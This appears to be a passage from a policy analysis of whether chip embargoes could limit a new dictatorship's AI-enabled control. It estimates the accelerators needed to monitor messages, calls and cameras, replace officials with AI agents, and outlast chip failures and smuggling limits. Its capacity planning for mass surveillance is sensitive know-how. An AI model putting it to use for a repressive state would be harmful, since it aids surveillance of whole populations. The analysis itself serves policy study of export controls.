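China has used its leverage to press regimes on fraud centres, borders and trade, but it has shown no interest in restraining surveillance, so its leverage does not protect the people those regimes rule. A democratic government that hoped China would cut off a new dictator would have to offer something in return, or wait for the dictator to offend Beijing.

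### Could a smaller state copy China?

China began working toward self-sufficiency in chips long before export controls made it necessary. It announced Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial self-sufficiency, in 2015, which Kondi cites as evidence that the controls did not cause the policy. The main state investment fund for chips raised about 690 billion yuan (some $95 billion) in three rounds between 2014 and 2024, and local governments and companies spent much more. For a decade, China could also still buy most foreign chipmaking machines and hire engineers who had worked abroad. Shortly before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies held more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory.

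The home market matters as much as the subsidies. Lisuan Tech, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2021, nearly went bankrupt before it began shipping China's first fully domestic gaming GPU. The card costs about $480 and performed close to an Nvidia model from 2021 in independent tests. Few people outside China would choose it, but the company has a very large protected market where it can sell its cards while it improves them.

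Russia has no such market. Suppose it built one accelerator factory for $10 billion, which is low for modern chips. If the factory captured the entire Russian market of $750 million a year and kept 30% of sales as profit, it would take 44 years to earn back its cost. In Myanmar, the same factory would cost more than a tenth of the country's annual economic output and would still need foreign lithography machines.

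Time is an even greater problem for a regime that has just seized power. Russia adopted a plan to replace foreign software in April 2015, but its digital ministry did not switch from Microsoft Teams to a Russian messenger until 2021. A chip factory is much harder to replace than software, and a junta would have either consolidated or lost power by the time it had trained the engineers.

A smaller state could still copy the easier parts of China's approach. It could assemble servers from Chinese boards, adapt open-weight models to the local language and train technicians to repair cameras and drones. It could imitate Huawei's stockpiling on a much smaller scale by buying accelerators before the seizure of power, while suppliers still treat it as an ordinary customer.

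## How much computing power consolidation needs and how long a stock lasts

The number of accelerators a group would need to stockpile before seizing power depends on what it wants them to do and how quickly they fail. By the rough estimates in this section, a regime that used computing power sparingly could monitor a whole population with one or two thousand accelerators. Replacing its officials with AI would take several times as many.

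This example assumes an imaginary country of 50 million people, 40 million of them adults, with 1 million surveillance cameras, about as many as Russian officials counted in 2024. It also assumes that the country has 10,000 accelerators of the H100 class on the day of the takeover, when imports stop. At the H100's release price of $34,000, given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the stock would have cost $340 million. It would be less than 0.1% of the world's total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100 equivalents around the start of 2026, counting each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

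### Messages and phone calls

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If every adult sends 100 messages a day, each 30 tokens long, the country produces 120 billion tokens a day, or 1.4 million a second.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how engineers ran a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 96 H100 chips. Some machines read the input and others wrote the answers. A machine with eight chips could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300, about 6,500 or 2,800 per chip. At that speed, reading the country's messages would take about 210 chips. Answering each message with a single token, such as yes or no, would take about 17 more.

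SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a lower speed on a different workload, with a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, processing the messages would take about 1,000 accelerators.

An estimate based on DeepSeek's own service falls in between. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in February 2025. It used an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. More than half of the input was already cached, so the service had to process 266 billion new tokens, over twice the number in the imaginary country's messages. Scaled to the country's volume, that is about 820 accelerators, including the capacity used to generate output.

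Getting the messages is probably harder than reading them. Many popular apps use end-to-end encryption, so the regime would have to force people onto a domestic app or take the text from their phones.

The estimate for phone calls assumes 200 million minutes of calls a day, which is ten minutes per adult if each call has two people on it. On average, about 139,000 calls would be in progress at any time. If one accelerator could transcribe 200 calls at once, which is also an assumption, transcription would take about 700 accelerators. Reading the transcripts would take another 70.

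### Cameras

The computing load from face matching depends mostly on whether the cameras or the data centre detect the faces. Suppose each camera detects faces itself and sends one a second to a data centre, day and night. This is a generous assumption, equal to about 1,700 sightings of every inhabitant a day. If turning a face into a template takes 25 billion operations and the accelerators run at a tenth of their peak speed, the whole country needs about 250 accelerators.

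If the cameras can't find faces themselves, the data centres have to decompress all the video. At an assumed 200 video streams per accelerator, a million cameras would need 5,000 accelerators. Old or cheap cameras could therefore require far more computing power than good ones, although the regime could put small processors next to the cameras to find the faces there.

The regime may also want software that detects things other than faces, such as a banner or a growing crowd. If a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 250 tokens a frame, it has to process 25 million tokens a second. A model of DeepSeek's size would need about 3,800 accelerators for this, if an image token takes as much computing as a text token. Writing a 250-token description of every frame would take another 9,000.

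A smaller model would be the obvious choice for this. DeepSeek's model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A model that used 4 billion would need roughly a ninth of the computing power, or about 400 accelerators.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | 210 | 1,000 | Efficiency of the servers |
| Transcribing and reading calls | 770 | 770 | One assumed speed |
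| Matching faces | 250 | 5,000 | Whether cameras find the faces |
| Checking a frame every ten seconds | 400 | 3,800 | Size of the model |
| Total | about 1,600 | about 10,600 | |

The high estimates add up to slightly more than the whole stock. But a regime that can't import more chips has good reason to use small models and better cameras, so the low total is the better guide. The estimates are daily averages, and people send more messages in the evening than overnight, so the regime would need perhaps twice as many accelerators to get every result immediately. Alternatively, it could leave less urgent work until night. The 760 H100s that the American rule on remote access allows would be enough to process the messages and faces at the low estimates, but not the calls as well.

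### Officials and training runs

Even with monitoring, people still have to read the alerts and run the state. A regime that didn't trust its officials might try to replace them with AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. If it ran 500,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would write 25 million tokens a second in total. At the LMSYS writing speed, this would take about 9,000 accelerators. DeepSeek's service wrote about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, counting the chips that were processing input, and at that rate the agents would need about 23,000 accelerators.

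Under either figure, each agent may not get 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that a server produces more in total when it handles many requests together, but each request then takes longer. When every user gets 50 tokens a second, an H100 manages only 74 tokens a second in total, according to SemiAnalysis. The agents would then need at least 340,000 accelerators, and several times more if the 74 includes input tokens, as it seems to. So on H100s the agents would have to work slowly. That matters little for tax files or permits, because 1.25 million agents at 20 tokens a second write as much as 500,000 at 50.

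The regime may not need that much output either. A human official works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while an agent can run all the time. If one hour of an agent's work replaces one hour of an official's, about 119,000 agents could do the work of 500,000 officials, and they would need about 5,600 accelerators at DeepSeek's rate. Monitoring would bring the total to 7,200 accelerators. These speeds are for a model from early 2025 that couldn't reliably do an official's job. A newer one might need several times more computing power per task, so this estimate is much less certain than the one for reading messages.

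Training a large model would be a poor use of the stock when the regime could download an open-weight one in an afternoon. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's H100s each ran at about 400 trillion operations a second while training the largest Llama 3 model. At that speed, 10,000 accelerators would take 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations and could do nothing else during that time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest publicly known run in its data, took about five times as many operations.

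### How fast the chips fail

If a fixed share of the accelerators fails each year and nobody replaces them, the stock after t years is

S(t) = S₀(1 − d)^t

where S₀ is the starting stock and d is the share lost each year.

Meta's Llama 3 report gives a rough value for d. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs, or about 9% over a year. If every fault destroyed a chip, the imaginary country would have 9,100 accelerators after one year, 7,500 after three, 6,200 after five and 3,900 after ten.

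The actual loss in the early years is probably smaller, because Meta counted interruptions to its training run rather than discarded chips, and a restart or minor repair fixes many faults. Large training runs also strain chips more than steady face matching would.

However, 54 days of data don't show how often chips fail as they age. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figures are controversial. If the annual failure rate doubled to 18% after the fifth year, the country would have about 2,300 working accelerators after ten years instead of 3,900. The owner could slow the wear by running the chips below full speed and keeping them cool.

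Even a little smuggling changes the result. If m accelerators arrive each year, the stock becomes

S(t) = S₀(1 − d)^t + m × [1 − (1 − d)^t] / d

and in the long run it settles at m/d. Russia's recorded Nvidia imports would buy at most about 720 accelerators a year. At that rate the stock would never fall below 8,000. To keep only the 1,600 needed for monitoring, the regime would have to bring in fewer than 150 a year, or about 18 servers. An embargo would have to be almost perfect to stop that.

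### Spare parts, power and cooling

If a model needs all eight chips in a server, one failed chip can put the other seven out of use. If each chip has a 9% chance of failing within a year, only 47% of servers would still have eight working chips at the end of it (0.91⁸ = 0.47), or about 590 of the original 1,250 if nobody moved chips between servers. If technicians stripped some servers to repair others, up to 1,137 could be complete. A few dozen people who can do this work could therefore keep thousands more chips in use. Models small enough to fit on one chip mostly avoid this problem.

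The other parts of a server seem to fail much less often. Meta recorded 21 interruptions from network cards, disks, power supplies, processors and similar parts, compared with 268 from all kinds of GPU faults.

Power and cooling failures are rarer but can stop a whole building. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so the 10,000 accelerators would need roughly 20 megawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, attributes about a third of the cost of a large AI campus to real estate and power infrastructure. Many countries would find it hard to make their own transformers, pumps and chillers. But hospitals, factories and office blocks use similar equipment, and China makes it, so a regime should find it much easier to buy than accelerators. Spreading the stock over several sites would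 limit the damage from any one breakdown.

### Software gains

While the stock shrinks, better software lets each remaining chip do more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed the relation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

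This number is very uncertain. The value of k comes from three families of Llama models, and the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family. Ho and colleagues also point out that progress may be faster for large training runs than for small ones.

A regime that runs models but doesn't train them benefits indirectly, because the same advances make models that are cheap to run more capable. Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks over three years, the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of five- to tenfold a year.

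A regime under embargo wouldn't get the full fall in cost, because part of it comes from new chips. Running DeepSeek's R1 at 50 tokens a second per user costs $4.38 per million tokens on rented H100s but $0.35 on B300s, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. A regime with H100s would miss out on that twelvefold saving. More memory alone makes a large difference. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a cost of $0.34 per million tokens.

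New software may also become less suited to old chips. SemiAnalysis ran the B300 partly with 4-bit numbers, which the H100's circuits can't multiply directly. A future open-weight model designed for chips like the B300, or for servers with much more memory, could run slowly on the regime's machines or not fit in their memory.

A threefold efficiency gain a year seems a cautious assumption for language models on a fixed stock of chips. The regime needs only a 10% gain to offset a 9% loss of chips (1/0.91 = 1.10). Its capacity would shrink along with the stock only for tasks such as decompressing video, where there is little left to improve.

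### More capacity, a smaller share

The regime's absolute capacity could therefore grow for years while it fell far behind the rest of the world. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. At that rate, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 would grow to about 39 million a year later. The table starts from that figure and assumes that growth continues at the same rate, that the regime loses 9% of its chips a year and that software triples the work each chip can do.

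| Years after the cut-off | Working accelerators | Capacity including software, in accelerators of year 0 | World stock, in H100 equivalents | Regime's share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 39 million | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1 | 9,100 | 27,000 | 101 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 200,000 | 690 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5 | 6,200 | 1.5 million | 4.6 billion | 1 in 740,000 |

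The last row should not be taken literally, because the world may not be able to build or power that many chips. Epoch AI finds that growth in new capacity has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. But even if the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the regime's share would fall by more than 90% in five years.

The gap widens even faster for AI agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year, because new chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in raw speed. The regime's H100s lack these improvements in memory and links.

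The loss of share would matter for competing with foreign AI companies or armies, but hardly for policing the capital.

### When the shortage binds

How soon the regime runs short depends much more on its starting stock and its ambitions than on the failure rate. The next table leaves out imports and software gains, so it makes the embargo look more effective than it would be.

| Starting stock | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Monitoring (1,600) | Monitoring and officials (7,200) |
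|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 455 | 377 | 195 | Short from the start | Short from the start |
| 10,000 | 9,100 | 7,500 | 3,900 | Enough for over 10 years | Short after 3.5 years |
| 100,000 | 91,000 | 75,000 | 39,000 | Enough for over 10 years | Enough for over 10 years |

With 500 accelerators, the regime could read messages and match faces at the low estimates for about a year, but it couldn't transcribe the country's calls too. It would have to limit whom it monitors, perhaps to people in the capital or a list of 100,000 suspects. Whether consolidation takes one year or ten, a cut-off is most likely to work against a regime like this, because it is short of accelerators from the first day.

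With 10,000 accelerators, the regime could monitor everybody throughout a ten-year consolidation. The embargo would limit the regime only if it also tried to replace its officials and needed more than three and a half years to do it. Even then, a software gain of 10% a year would be enough for it to continue. Running all 500,000 agents around the clock at DeepSeek's rate, in addition to monitoring, would take about 25,000 accelerators, so the regime would be short immediately.

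A regime with 100,000 chips could in theory run all of this for well over a decade, though the chips might fail from age sooner. Few countries outside the leading chip supply chain have that many today. But stocks are growing quickly everywhere, so the later a takeover happens, the more chips the regime is likely to start with. Controls that began only after the takeover could not reduce that starting stock.

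### Whether control needs the best models

These estimates assume that the regime's needs stay the same, but those needs may grow. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 70 times the imaginary country's stock. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the supply of chips. People who get better AI tend to find more uses for it, and a security service might do the same. It could start by using AI to flag messages and later want a model to investigate every flagged person for hours.

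The regime's opponents will also have AI. Foreign intelligence agencies could use newer models to break into its systems, and exiles could use them to write software that gets past its internet filter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A regime that relied on open-weight models would defend itself with weaker tools than its opponents had, and might lack the computing power to make up for it.

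Most of the work of controlling a population doesn't get harder as AI improves. Matching a face will be no harder in 2030 than in 2026, and people will still plan protests in ordinary language. Small models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A regime could run such a model on gaming cards, which are much easier to smuggle than H100s.

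The reply seems right for monitoring but largely wrong for cyber defence and censorship, where the regime faces opponents who are also improving. It is unclear whether it holds for replacing officials and commanders with AI. If current open-weight models are nearly good enough, a few thousand old accelerators may be enough. If the work requires models that only the largest data centres can run, an embargo could keep the regime dependent on people who might refuse its orders.

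### Robots

Walking, climbing stairs and pushing through crowds wear out a robot's joints and batteries, and software can't make up for that. People will also damage some robots on purpose. There is little public evidence on how long a police robot would last. If 30% of the fleet dropped out each year without new parts, about 3,400 of 10,000 robots would still work after three years and 1,700 after five, compared with 7,500 and 6,200 of the same number of accelerators. At that rate, the regime would have to import 3,000 robots a year, or the parts to repair as many, to keep all 10,000 working. Shipments on that scale are harder to hide than 18 servers, and they would let the manufacturer's government put pressure on the regime for as long as the robots were in use.
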